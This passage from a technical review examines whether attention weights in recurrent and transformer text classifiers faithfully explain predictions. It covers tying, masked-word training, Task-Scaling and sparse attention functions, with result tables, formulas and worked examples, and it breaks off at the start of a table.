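Tutek and Šnajder used the classification datasets of Jain and Wallace and averaged each result over five runs. The table shows their results for additive attention. Each cell gives the F1 score in percent with the trained weights, then the points lost from shuffling the weights, then the points lost from making them uniform.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Concatenation | Tying | Masked words |
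|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2; 5.0; 2.8 | 83.7; 4.7; 1.9 | 83.5; 18.0; 7.0 | 82.8; 15.6; 5.9 |
| AG News | 95.9; 3.9; 2.3 | 95.9; 2.6; 1.5 | 95.0; 14.6; 3.3 | 95.2; 6.6; 1.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9; 14.1; 9.8 | 91.3; 28.2; 25.0 | 91.4; 43.2; 39.7 | 91.5; 66.0; 76.3 |
| IMDb | 88.3; 13.4; 10.0 | 88.3; 14.0; 10.2 | 87.1; 43.3; 56.2 | 87.5; 26.5; 22.8 |
| Anemia | 92.4; 22.4; 21.6 | 92.8; 22.2; 19.3 | 91.3; 27.6; 31.4 | 89.7; 37.7; 35.0 |

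Tying is the most dependable of the four methods. It increased the loss from both shuffled and uniform weights on every dataset, including with dot-product attention. On SST, the loss from shuffling rose from 5.0 to 18.0 points, while F1 fell by 0.7 points. On IMDb, the loss from uniform weights rose from 10.0 to 56.2 points, while F1 fell by 1.2 points. Concatenation made a clear difference only on 20 Newsgroups, where the task is to tell baseball posts from hockey posts. Tutek and Šnajder left the residual connection out of their table because its results were close to those of concatenation.

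Masked-word prediction gives less consistent results. With dot-product attention, shuffling the weights lowered performance on SST by 5.4 points for the masked-word model and 6.5 for the ordinary one. On IMDb, the drops were 18.5 and 22.9 points. In these two cases, the extra task made predictions slightly less dependent on the weights. It also lowered F1 by up to 2.7 points, slightly more than tying did.

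On the short texts of SST and AG News, uniform weights hurt performance much less than shuffling did, as in the four-word example. Tutek attributes the small effects on these datasets to the shortness of the texts. Uniform weights still give the decisive word about 6 percent of the attention in a 17-word sentence, but only 0.4 percent in a 234-word review.

The largest losses in F1 are hard to compare, because when a model starts giving every text the same label, its F1 depends on which label that is. If neutral words had logits just below zero, uniform weights would make almost every long review come out negative, and F1, which measures success on the positive class, would fall to about zero. If the neutral logits were just above zero, almost every review would come out positive, and F1 on a balanced dataset would be about 67 percent, even though both models depend on attention to the same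 degree. On Anemia with dot-product attention, uniform weights lowered the tied model's F1 from 91.0 to exactly 0, and Tutek and Šnajder omitted the Diabetes dataset because every change to the weights produced an F1 of 0 there. These results show that attention mattered, but a loss of 76 points is not evidence of a better repair than a loss of 40.

For this reason Tutek also measured the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. In the four-word example with neutral words, uniform weights leave the label unchanged but raise the squared error from about 0.002 to 0.09. The experiments now covered simple recurrent networks and gated recurrent units, a relative of the LSTM, with one to three layers, and tying penalties based on absolute distance and on a mixture of absolute and squared distance. *Toward Practical Usage of the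 Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2022), a journal article that extends the 2020 work, reports that once the weights have been altered, tying lowers F1 by 0.14 and raises the Brier score by 0.07 on average.

With the default initial values for its query vector, dot-product attention always converged to uniform weights, so altering the weights had no effect, whichever penalty was used. Drawing the initial values from a standard normal distribution fixed this. The classifier could still reach its usual scores with uniform attention, which is another sign that these tasks depend little on attention.

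### Is the word in the state, and does the classifier use it?

A loss from shuffling shows that the states have different logits, which Mohankumar and colleagues had also achieved by lowering conicity. To find out whether the states had become more informative about their own words, Tutek and Šnajder estimated the mutual information between states and embeddings. This quantity is hard to compute for continuous vectors, so they followed Voita and colleagues and replaced each vector with the label of a cluster. They took up to a million occurrences of 1,000 words, grouped the embeddings and the states separately into 1,000 clusters each, and computed

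$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $a$ is the cluster of an embedding and $b$ the cluster of the state at the same position. The value is zero if a state's cluster gives no clue to the word, and it grows as the clue gets better.

They also measured how strongly each hidden state alone would determine the label. For correctly classified texts, they calculated the probability that the correct class would get if one position held all the attention, then averaged it over all positions. An average near 0.5 means that most positions would produce an uncertain prediction, and an average near 1 means that almost any position would produce a confident one. Each table cell gives the mutual information for the 1,000 most frequent words, then this average probability, both for additive attention.

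| Dataset | Ordinary | Residual | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.32; 0.71 | 5.06; 0.69 | 4.87; 0.59 | 3.66; 0.63 |
| AG News | 1.94; 0.89 | 5.47; 0.82 | 4.08; 0.62 | 3.85; 0.70 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.57; 0.81 | 4.35; 0.55 | 3.99; 0.58 | 3.68; 0.51 |
| IMDb | 2.46; 0.63 | 5.00; 0.61 | 5.19; 0.53 | 3.73; 0.56 |
| Anemia | 3.71; 0.57 | 5.25; 0.55 | 4.24; 0.53 | 4.02; 0.52 |

All three changes raised the mutual information on every dataset. This is the study's most direct evidence that a state came to represent its word, and it supports the suspicion that ordinary training discards much of the input. The gain from tying was much smaller on the long hospital notes in the Anemia dataset than on the other datasets. The pattern was similar on a random sample of words, weighted towards the common ones.

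The most instructive case is the residual model on AG News, which has the highest mutual information in the table, yet its average position would still give the correct class a probability of 0.82. So the states identified their words very well, but most of them also contained the prediction for the whole article. The clusters show whether information about the word is present, but not whether the classifier's one direction responds to it. Tying did better here, with an average probability of 0.62, although its mutual information was lower.

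The average probability would also fall if a model became less confident about everything, and Tutek and Šnajder did not scale it by the confidence of the final prediction. They asked only that classification performance not suffer. A low average also does not show that the positions with high probabilities are the right ones.

Tutek and Šnajder's plots of individual sentences show that, in the ordinary model, most words of a confidently classified SST sentence would each have given nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. In the tied model, neutral words stayed close to the decision boundary and a few words stood out. One plot exposed a defect in all the models, which called a sentence negative merely because of the word "difficult". When a model was unsure about a sentence, the plots for the ordinary and modified versions looked much alike, and Tutek and Šnajder suspect that leakage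 occurs only when the model is confident.

Tutek and Šnajder also repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment, in which a second model learns to copy a trained model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. Making the attention different reduced the accuracy of the copying more when the original model had trained on masked words. Tutek and Šnajder conclude little from this, because a model trained to repeat another's mistakes will probably exploit the same patterns, and because nobody can tell whether different attention is wrong or another valid explanation without knowing which words are relevant.

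### Sentiment words and human judgement

For the two sentiment datasets, Tutek measured how much attention went to words in an opinion lexicon, a list of about 6,800 positive and negative words. In the ordinary models, these words received 25 percent of the attention on SST and 26 percent on IMDb. With the squared-distance version of tying, their share rose to 38 and 46 percent. Masked-word training also raised it to 46 percent on IMDb, but only to 32 percent on SST, where nearly all of the increase went to positive words. These are averages over all three kinds of recurrent network and all three depths.

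Concatenation also raised the share, to 34 percent on SST and 38 percent on IMDb. This makes sense if the lexicon test measures plausibility, as Tutek intends, because an attention layer that receives the embeddings can more easily pick out words such as "superb", whether or not the hidden states at other positions already contain the same sentiment. The increase would be odd if the test measured faithfulness, because in the 2020 experiments concatenation had barely changed how much the predictions on these datasets depended on attention.

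The lexicon also lacks many words that express an opinion only in film reviews, and Tutek expects that these account for much of the attention on supposedly neutral words. More generally, a list of words with fixed sentiment favours a method that pulls states towards fixed embeddings. A model may need "not" as much as "good" to interpret "not good" correctly, but attention on "not" would count against it.

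Tutek and Šnajder are less careful about the distinction in their 2020 paper, where they define faithful attention by which words a human reader judges relevant. By that definition, a heat map that reveals a classifier's reliance on "verified purchase" would count as unfaithful.

This matters less for the measurements than for the conclusions, since neither the shuffling test nor the mutual information involves human judgement. Tutek and Šnajder ask for datasets with human rationales so that researchers can find out when attention is reliable, but agreement with those rationales would again measure plausibility. Planting a word that the model is known to rely on would test faithfulness better.

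They write that the methods are "by no means foolproof" and that a single bad explanation could do harm where decisions matter. Tutek adds that the penalties reduce leakage and blockage but don't eliminate them, and that finding the right penalty strength takes time, especially in large models that have other penalties to balance. Tutek would prefer an architecture without these faults, and notes that residual connections should prevent blockage in transformers.

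Bastings and Filippova's argument against attention as an explanation still applies, because the hidden states may have mixed in information from other words before attention weighs them. Tying reduces this mixing, but the heat map doesn't show how much remains. A developer would also have to inspect the per-word logits or compare the weights with a gradient method, which makes the heat map less convenient.

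### Deeper encoders

In 2020, Tutek and Šnajder also stacked two or three LSTM layers, keeping the settings they had chosen for one. In the ordinary model, predictions became nearly independent of attention. The drop in performance from shuffling the attention weights on IMDb shrank from 13.4 points with one layer to 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. On 20 Newsgroups, it shrank from 14.1 to 5.6 and then to zero. This is as expected if leakage is the cause, because each added layer can mix information across the hidden states again.

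Tying still worked well on the short texts with three layers. Shuffling the attention weights lowered the score by 13.9 points on SST and 12.8 on AG News. On IMDb, however, the loss from shuffling shrank from 43.3 points with one layer to 21.3 with three, and the loss from uniform weights fell from 56.2 to 7.6. On 20 Newsgroups, shuffling still lowered the three-layer tied model's score by 39.3 points, but the model scored 3 points of F1 below the ordinary one.

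The results for masked-word training vary widely. On AG News, the loss from shuffling was 6.6 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 62.5 with three, and on IMDb uniform weights reduced the three-layer model's F1 to zero. Tutek and Šnajder call these experiments preliminary and advise taking them "with a grain of salt". Tutek later estimated mutual information for several depths and types of network and found a similar pattern. Tying raised the estimates consistently, with little variation between runs, while masked-word training varied a lot and brought no consistent gain.

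### Later evidence for tying

Jukić and colleagues chose tying over masked-word training for their comparison of explanation methods because it had proved more efficient and more stable. In their bidirectional LSTM, tying brought the average correlation between methods to 0.86 on SST, 0.93 on question classification, 0.88 on subjectivity and 0.80 on IMDb. The conicity penalty did slightly better on SST and question classification but much worse on subjectivity and IMDb. With tying, F1 did not change on SST and question classification, and fell by 3 points on subjectivity and IMDb. That drop is larger than in the 2020 experiments, though Jukić and colleagues deliberately used strong penalties.

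They also found the methods agreed least on the texts the model learned most easily. On SST without tying, the average correlation was 0.24 for easy texts and 0.36 for ambiguous ones. Jukić and colleagues suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for its label that small changes to any one word hardly affect the prediction, which leaves gradient-based methods little to measure. Tying raised the correlation for easy texts to 0.57, still below the 0.63 for ambiguous ones.

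## Can a fixed score for each word improve attention-based explanations?

Task-Scaling multiplies each hidden state by a learned score that depends only on the word at that position, whereas conicity penalties and tying constrain what the state contains. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) introduced the method and reported more faithful explanations with little loss in performance. Most of the gain was in a combined score, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. The attention weights themselves, which a heat map shows, usually got worse at identifying the single most important word.

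### One number per word

The idea comes from bag-of-words classifiers, which ignore word order and give each word in the vocabulary one weight. Such a weight is easy to interpret because "superb" counts the same in every review. Task-Scaling keeps the usual context-dependent hidden states and attention weights, and multiplies in a word score $\omega$:

$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t\, \omega_{x_t} h_t$$

There are three ways of computing the score from the word's embedding $e_x$. The linear version learns one number $u_x$ for each word, multiplies the embedding by it, and adds up the entries. The feature-wise version learns a separate number for every entry of the embedding:

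$$\omega_x = \sum_j u_x\, e_{x,j} \qquad\qquad \omega_x = \sum_j u_{x,j}\, e_{x,j}$$

The convolutional version starts like the linear one, but passes the scaled embedding through 15 learned filters before summing the results. Each filter covers one word at a time, so a word's score doesn't depend on its context.

Suppose "superb" has the embedding (0.2, 0.5, −0.1), whose entries sum to 0.6. With $u_x = 2.5$, the linear version gives it a score of 1.5. The feature-wise version gives it the same score with the numbers (1, 3, 2). Chrysostomou and Aletras kept the embeddings frozen during training, so both versions amount to a table with one adjustable number for each word. On SST, the feature-wise version uses about 4.1 million parameters to produce that table, while the linear version uses 13,686. Both versions can express the same sets of scores, so any difference in their results must come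 from how training proceeds.

Take the text "superb cast", with attention weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose sentiment has leaked from "superb" into the state at "cast", so that both states would contribute a logit of 3 at full weight. In an ordinary model, "superb" contributes 1.2 to the final logit and "cast" contributes 1.8. Multiplying by word scores of 1.5 and 0.1 changes these contributions to 1.8 and 0.18. The low score for "cast" suppresses most of the leaked sentiment, but a heat map of the attention weights would still shade "cast" more darkly than "superb".

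The example also shows a new problem with the weights, because different attention weights can give the same prediction. The classifier depends on the products of weight and score, here 0.6 and 0.06. Attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with word scores of 0.75 and 0.3 give the same products but the opposite heat map. A trained model has less freedom because a word must have the same score in every text that contains it, but the training loss still doesn't depend on how each product is divided between weight and score.

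### Attention multiplied by its gradient

Serrano and Smith had introduced the combined score in 2019. They calculated how fast the probability of the predicted class changes as one attention weight changes, then multiplied this gradient by the weight. When they erased states in order of this product, the decision often flipped after slightly fewer erasures than when they used the gradient alone. They used both rankings to look for smaller sets of states that would change the decision, and did not treat either as the true order of importance.

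For a two-class model with a single attention layer, it is easy to see why the product works better. With Task-Scaling, the logit is

$$z = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\omega_{x_t}\, w^\top h_t + b \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha_t \frac{\partial z}{\partial \alpha_t} = \alpha_t\,\omega_{x_t}\, w^\top h_t$$

The product is the position's whole contribution to the logit. Using the probability of the predicted class instead of the logit multiplies all the contributions by the same factor and makes those that support the prediction positive, so the ranking runs from strongest support to strongest opposition. In an ordinary model, where $\omega$ is 1, the gradient includes only the hidden state's part of the contribution. In a Task-Scaling model, it also includes the word score. In the two-word example, the gradient-scaled weights are 1.8 for "superb" and 0.18 for "cast", which ranks them correctly.

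### What happened when words were deleted

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested five encoders: a bidirectional LSTM, a bidirectional gated recurrent unit, a convolutional network that looks at up to seven neighbouring words, a network that processes each word separately, and BERT, a large pretrained transformer. They added the same kind of attention layer on top of each, so the BERT results concern this layer and not the attention inside BERT. They combined the encoders with additive and dot-product attention on SST, IMDb, AG News, the Anemia hospital notes and the tweets about drug side effects, and trained every model three times.

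For the erasure test, they deleted words from the input, not hidden states, and reran the whole model. They measured how often deleting the top-ranked word flipped the decision, and what fraction of the words they had to delete before it flipped. The table gives averages over encoders and datasets for ordinary models and the linear version.

| Ranking | Attention | Flips from top word, ordinary | Flips, linear version | Fraction deleted, ordinary | Fraction, linear version |
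|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | Additive | 8.4% | 7.3% | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Raw weight | Dot-product | 5.4% | 4.3% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gradient | Additive | 8.2% | 10.2% | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Gradient | Dot-product | 6.9% | 10.9% | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Weight × gradient | Additive | 11.7% | 14.0% | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Weight × gradient | Dot-product | 8.2% | 11.8% | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Chrysostomou and Aletras report that Task-Scaling did better in 12 of 18 comparisons on the top-word test, counting all three versions. It did worse in all six comparisons that used raw attention weights. Task-Scaling therefore made the darkest word on a heat map of those weights less likely to be one that could change the decision.

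Raw weights did improve on the fraction of words deleted, from 0.60 to 0.52 with dot-product attention. Both results are possible if the ranking of the words below the top one improved. On IMDb, for instance, deleting the top word flipped 5.0 percent of decisions instead of 6.6 percent, but the fraction of words deleted fell from 0.38 to 0.31. On SST, raw weights got worse on both measures.

Even this improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the doctoral thesis *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications* (Chrysostomou, 2022) reports somewhat different figures for the same tests. In the thesis, the fraction for raw dot-product weights fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, while top-word flips fell from 4.89 to 3.93 percent. The gain for gradient-scaled weights held up much better. Their fraction fell from 0.37 to 0.22, and flips rose from 8.47 to 11.36 percent.

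#### Encoders that mix words gained most

If Task-Scaling counteracts leakage, it should help most in encoders that mix words together, and the 2021 results fit this. With gradient-scaled weights and the linear version, the fraction of words deleted fell from 0.44 to 0.20 for the LSTM and from 0.43 to 0.16 for the gated recurrent unit, but only from 0.17 to 0.15 for the network that processes each word separately. With raw weights, the fraction fell for the two recurrent encoders and BERT. It rose from 0.41 to 0.43 and from 0.45 to 0.47 for the other two encoders, which have little or no leakage, so adding the word score made their raw weights slightly less informative.

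BERT was the only encoder whose raw weights improved on both measures. The linear version raised its top-word flips from 4.8 to 6.2 percent and lowered the fraction from 0.59 to 0.46. But the convolutional version lowered the flips to 3.7 percent and also made gradient-scaled weights worse. Chrysostomou and Aletras suspect that BERT's heavy mixing of context caused this, though the filters operate on word embeddings, before any mixing.

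In the thesis, Chrysostomou also applied the linear version to the final states of BERT and two related transformers, ranking words by the transformers' own last-layer attention. With this change, raw weights needed fewer deletions than before on four of five datasets and the same number on the fifth. On a reading comprehension task, the fraction of words deleted fell from 0.40 to 0.23. Raw weights also did better than gradient-scaled ones on four of the datasets, whereas gradient-scaled weights had clearly done better in the smaller models. Adding salience-guided training, another of Chrysostomou's methods, generally gave worse results than either method alone.

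### A better explanation or a model that is easier to explain?

Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared gradient-scaled attention with three methods that don't use attention weights: integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the embedding, and word omission, which measures how much the predicted probability falls when a word is left out. Gradient-scaled attention needed fewer deletions in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they used it on models with Task-Scaling and used the other three methods on ordinary models, so the difference could come partly from the change in the model rather than from a better explanation method.

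Their appendix contains the fairer comparison, with every method applied to the same modified models. On average across its encoders and datasets, integrated gradients required deleting 35% of the words in ordinary models with additive attention, but only 20% after Task-Scaling. For gradient-scaled attention, the share fell from 32% to about 18%. With dot-product attention, both methods required deleting 22% after Task-Scaling. Most of the advantage in the main comparison thus came from the modified model, which improved the scores of several methods.

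Integrated gradients did less well in the thesis. With additive attention, they still required deleting 40% of the words after Task-Scaling, twice as many as gradient-scaled attention. The gradient multiplied by the embedding came closer, falling from 40% to 25% with Task-Scaling. The two sets of results differ on how much attention adds to a gradient method, but in both, changing the model helped methods that ignore attention.

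One possible reason is that Task-Scaling makes decisions easier to flip. In an ordinary model, deleting an important word redistributes its attention among the remaining words, and the context vector stays about as long as before. With Task-Scaling, the remaining words may all have scores near zero. The context vector then shrinks, and the classifier predicts whichever label its constant term $b$ favours. Returning to a default may be reasonable when the evidence has been removed, but it means that a lower fraction doesn't by itself show a better ranking. The 2021 comparison didn't test a random ranking of the words in the modified models, which would have shown how much easier their decisions were to flip.

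Chrysostomou later added comprehensiveness and sufficiency, normalised by how the model behaves when every embedding is replaced with zeros. Gradient-scaled attention still improved with Task-Scaling for all five encoders. Because the normalisation partly corrects for differences between models, it is less likely that the whole gain comes from predictions being easier to flip.

### Should the explanation include the word score?

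The word score multiplies the hidden state just as the attention weight does, so an explanation that leaves it out omits part of the computation. A simple remedy would be to shade each word by $\alpha_t\,\omega_{x_t}$, the number that multiplies its state. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested rankings by raw weights, gradients, and the product of the two, but not by this number. The product of weight and gradient includes the word score along with the classifier's response to the state.

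Shading words by $\alpha_t\,\omega_{x_t}$ would need no gradients, but the products would no longer be shares, because they need not sum to 1 and can be negative when a word's score is negative. They also would not show which label a word supports. For example, a word with a negative score supports the positive label if its state points towards the negative label.

It is hard to tell which class a word indicates from its learned score, for the same reason. In the linear version for IMDb, the words with the most extreme values of $u_x$ included "excellent", "perfect" and "waste", so training did find words that matter to the task. But the signs did not match the classes, although Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected something like a bag-of-words model. In the tweets about drug side effects, "withdrawal" had a negative value and "sick" a positive one. They attribute this to complex relationships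 between words and labels, but the formula offers simpler reasons. It multiplies $u_x$ by the sum of the embedding's entries, which can be negative, and then by a state that can point toward either class.

For the small classifiers, the gradient-scaled weight is the better explanation because it combines all these factors and ranks words by their contribution. However, it still describes the contribution of a position, whose state may hold information from other words. It also raises Bastings and Filippova's question again of why one would not simply use a gradient method. A developer could reasonably adopt Task-Scaling to make a classifier's predictions easier to trace to particular words, but it is much harder to justify as a way to make an ordinary attention heat map trustworthy.

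### The effect on F1

Most F1 scores stayed within one to three points of the ordinary model's. On IMDb, AG News and the hospital notes, no version lost more than 2 points. The largest drop was on SST, where the feature-wise version lowered BERT with dot-product attention from 0.91 to 0.85. The linear version lowered BERT's SST score by 2 points with either kind of attention, and the convolutional version did not lower it. Chrysostomou's thesis gives the largest loss as 2 points, which overlooks the 6-point drop on SST.

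The smaller encoders often improved. On SST, none of them got worse, and the convolutional network with additive attention rose from 0.74 to 0.80 with the feature-wise version. On the tweets, the network that processes each word separately rose from 0.68 to 0.74 with additive attention. Because the embeddings were frozen, the word scores were the only trainable parameters specific to individual words, which may be why they helped. An ordinary model with trainable embeddings would have been a useful comparison, because it might have improved as much without any scaling.

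## Does sparse attention single out the words that matter?

Sparse attention replaces softmax, which gives every word some weight, with a function that can set weights to exactly zero. In experiments from 2016 to 2022, this usually reduced accuracy little or not at all, and it often left only a few words with any weight. However, a zero weight removes only the hidden state at that word's position, and the hidden states of neighbouring words may already contain information about it.

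### Sparsemax

The best-known of these functions is sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016). It treats the attention scores of a text as the coordinates of a point and returns the closest point whose coordinates are valid weights, meaning that none is negative and they sum to 1:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(s) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \lVert p - s \rVert^2$$

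The set $\Delta$ of all valid weights is the probability simplex, which for three words is a triangle. At each corner one word has all the weight, and along each edge one word has none. The point closest to the scores often lies on an edge or at a corner, where some weights are exactly zero. Softmax weights always lie inside the triangle, because an exponential is never zero.

To compute sparsemax, one subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero, so that $\alpha_t = \max(0, s_t - \tau)$. Finding the threshold takes two steps. First, sort the scores from highest to lowest and find the largest $k$ for which

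$$1 + k\,s_{(k)} > \sum_{j \le k} s_{(j)}$$

This $k$ is the number of words that keep some weight. Then set the threshold so that their weights sum to 1:

$$\tau = \frac{\sum_{j \le k} s_{(j)} - 1}{k}$$

If three words have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the condition holds for $k = 2$, since 2.6 is more than 1.8, but fails for $k = 3$, since 1.3 is less than 1.9. Only the first two words therefore keep any weight. The threshold is (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4, and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Softmax would give 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18.

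The number of zero weights depends on how far apart the scores are, and the model learns the scores, so sparsemax allows zeros but doesn't guarantee them. If the scores were ten times smaller, sparsemax would give all three words some weight (0.37, 0.35 and 0.28).

### Setting the degree of sparsity

Two later families of functions have a parameter for sparsity. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, introduced entmax. Its parameter is usually written as α, but here it is $\gamma$, to keep it apart from the attention weights:

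$$\alpha_t = \big[(\gamma - 1)\,s_t - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\gamma - 1)}$$

The subscript + means that negative values become zero, and $\tau$ is again the threshold that makes the weights sum to 1. With $\gamma = 2$ this is sparsemax, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 it becomes softmax. Any $\gamma$ above 1 can produce exact zeros. A popular choice is $\gamma = 1.5$, which gives the three words in the example weights of 0.53, 0.39 and 0.08. Researchers still use entmax, as in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), and some have built it into transformers.

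Sparsegen, from Laha et al. (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to SoftMax*, adds a term to the sparsemax formula. In its simplest version, the weights minimise

$$\lVert p - s \rVert^2 - \lambda \lVert p \rVert^2 \qquad \lambda < 1$$

Concentrated weights have a larger squared length than evenly spread ones, so a larger $\lambda$ favours sparser attention. Expanding the squares shows that sparsegen equals sparsemax applied to $s/(1-\lambda)$. In the example, $\lambda = 0.5$ doubles the scores and gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while $\lambda = 0.8$ puts all the weight on the first word. Because $\lambda$ only rescales the scores, a model could undo its effect by learning smaller ones, so $\lambda$ encourages sparsity but does not determine how sparse the attention is.

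### The claim that sparse attention is easier to interpret

Martins and Astudillo suggested that sparsemax could identify the words potentially relevant to a decision and so make a model more interpretable. Peters and colleagues likewise call dense attention wasteful and less interpretable. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) gives as a reason that the weights sum to 1, so any weight softmax gives to irrelevant words is taken from the relevant ones.

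The original evidence that sparse attention singles out the words that matter was slim. Martins and Astudillo trained a recurrent network on SNLI, where a model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Test accuracy was 82.20 percent with sparsemax, 82.08 with softmax and 80.99 without attention, so sparsity did not reduce accuracy. To show that the weights were interpretable, they printed four premises and highlighted the words with non-zero weight. For a premise about a boy on a camel and the hypothesis that a boy is riding an animal, the highlighted words were "rides on" and "camel".

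These selections are compact and plausible, but four correctly classified examples are weak evidence that the model relied on the highlighted words. The other words could also influence the prediction in two ways. The encoder could carry information from them to the highlighted positions. It also passed its final premise state to the hypothesis encoder, whose output bypassed the attention layer and went to the classifier.

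### Few hidden states are not few words

This gap between states and words is the main objection in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021). The paper notes that recurrent translation models used before attention passed only the encoder's last state to the rest of the network, which is equivalent to attention with a weight of 1 on the last position and 0 everywhere else. Such attention is as sparse as possible, but it doesn't show which words mattered, because the last state summarises the whole sentence.

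They used IMDb, SST and 20 Newsgroups to test two encoders, a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention and a small two-layer transformer with dot-product attention. The LSTM's baseline accuracy was 0.90 on IMDb, 0.91 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.82 on SST, and the transformer's was 0.89, 0.91 and 0.79. They don't report accuracies for the sparse versions, so the effect of sparsity on these models' accuracy is unknown.

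They first measured how many words influence each hidden state. For a state $h_p$, they computed how strongly its length responds to a small change in each word's embedding, and divided by the total to get shares $g_i$ that sum to 1. They then took the entropy of the shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \log g_i$$

A value of 0 means one word has all the influence on the state, and 1 means all $n$ words have equal influence. The table shows the averages with softmax and then with sparsemax. It also shows the average Kendall correlation of attention with word gradients, word omission and the gradient for each hidden state.

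| Model and dataset | Entropy of influence on a state | Word gradient | Word omission | State gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.77 → 0.98 |
| LSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.75 → 0.68 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.35 → 0.34 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.76 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
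| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.48 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.14 | 0.62 → 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.73 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

The entropies are high. In a 19-word sentence, the average length in SST, an entropy of 0.91 is equivalent to about 15 words having equal influence and the rest having none. Even the sparse transformer's 0.63 corresponds to about 6 words. A heat map with one shaded word could therefore hide the influence of most of the sentence. This is the study's strongest result, and it doesn't depend on comparing sparse and ordinary attention.

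Meister and colleagues also suspect that sparsity makes the mixing worse. If the classifier can receive only a few states, training may push the encoder to pack more of the text into them. They see a parallel in the adversarial experiments of 2019, which they repeated. Accuracy on IMDb fell to 0.76 when they changed a trained LSTM's attention but kept its parameters, and stayed at 0.90 when they trained a new model from scratch with attention that differed similarly from the original. Presumably the new model's encoder had moved the information to the states that received attention.

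The paper's entropies don't support the reasonable suspicion that sparsemax makes each state depend on more words. Entropy was lower with sparsemax in five of the six comparisons, so on average each state depended on slightly fewer words. But the differences are small compared with the variation between states, and the safest conclusion is that sparsemax left the number of words each state depends on roughly unchanged.

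#### A contradiction about the importance of words

In a second experiment, Meister and colleagues tested whether predictions depend on fewer words when attention is sparse. They varied the sparsity through sparsegen's $\lambda$, computed each word's share of the importance for the output, and took the entropy of these shares. The entropy was quite high in every setting. They conclude that it increases as attention becomes sparser.

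Their figures show the opposite. The correlation between $\lambda$ and the entropy is negative for both encoders on all three datasets, ranging from −0.409 to −0.935. They state that a larger $\lambda$ gives sparser attention, and the formula confirms this, so taken literally, the correlations mean that importance became more concentrated as attention became sparser. The conference version by Meister and colleagues contains the same contradiction, and the appendix to the later version doesn't resolve it. Either the signs in the table or the sentence that interprets them must be wrong, so the direction of the effect is unknown. We can still rely on the finding that importance remained spread over many words, with or without sparse attention.

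#### Correlations that ties distort

The third experiment measured the correlation between attention and the importance of words. On IMDb, the correlation fell as $\lambda$ rose, and Meister and colleagues infer that sparsity may make attention less faithful. But in the full results in their appendix, the correlation fell in seven comparisons and rose in five when sparsemax replaced softmax. The largest fall was from 0.67 to 0.44, for the transformer on IMDb, and the largest rise was from 0.25 to 0.45, for the LSTM on SST.

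The measure also gives sparse attention a lower score because it produces many ties. The version of Kendall's correlation that they used, τ-b, compares every pair of words and is lower when one ranking ties pairs that the other separates. Suppose that sparse attention keeps 10 words of a 200-word review, and that these are the 10 words with the largest gradients, in the right order. The other 190 words are tied at zero, so attention orders only 1,945 of the 19,900 pairs. The correlation is then the square root of 1,945/19,900, or 0.31, although no weights with that many zeros could agree better with the gradients.

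The limit is less severe for short texts, at 0.55 when 3 of 19 words are kept. One would therefore expect the correlation to fall on the long IMDb reviews even if the weights stayed on the right words. How much of the fall comes from ties depends on how many weights were zero, which Meister and colleagues do not report. Checking whether the attended words are among the most important ones would have avoided the problem.

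Ties have the opposite effect on the last column of the table. A state with zero weight also has a gradient of exactly zero, because neither the context vector nor the threshold depends on it. The correlation leaves out pairs that are tied in both rankings and counts every pair of a kept and a dropped state as agreement. With 10 of 200 states kept, the correlation would be at least 0.95 even if attention ranked those ten in the reverse of their gradient order. The LSTM's correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 confirm that dropped states don't matter, but they are weak evidence that the remaining weights are in the right order.

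### Explanations as messages

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, reached a more favourable view of sparsity using a different test, which treats an explanation as a message. A classifier labels a text, an explainer passes on a few of the text's words in no particular order, and a "layperson" tries to guess the classifier's label from those words alone. The communication success rate is the share of texts for which the guess matches the classifier's label, whether or not that label is correct. In most of the experiments, the layperson was a simple linear model trained on such messages.

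The classifiers were again bidirectional LSTMs with additive attention. With softmax, the message was a fixed number of top-weighted words, from 4 to 10 depending on the dataset. With sparsemax, it was every word with a non-zero weight, so its length varied from text to text.

| Dataset | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, sparsemax | Words kept by sparsemax | Success, softmax | Success, sparsemax |
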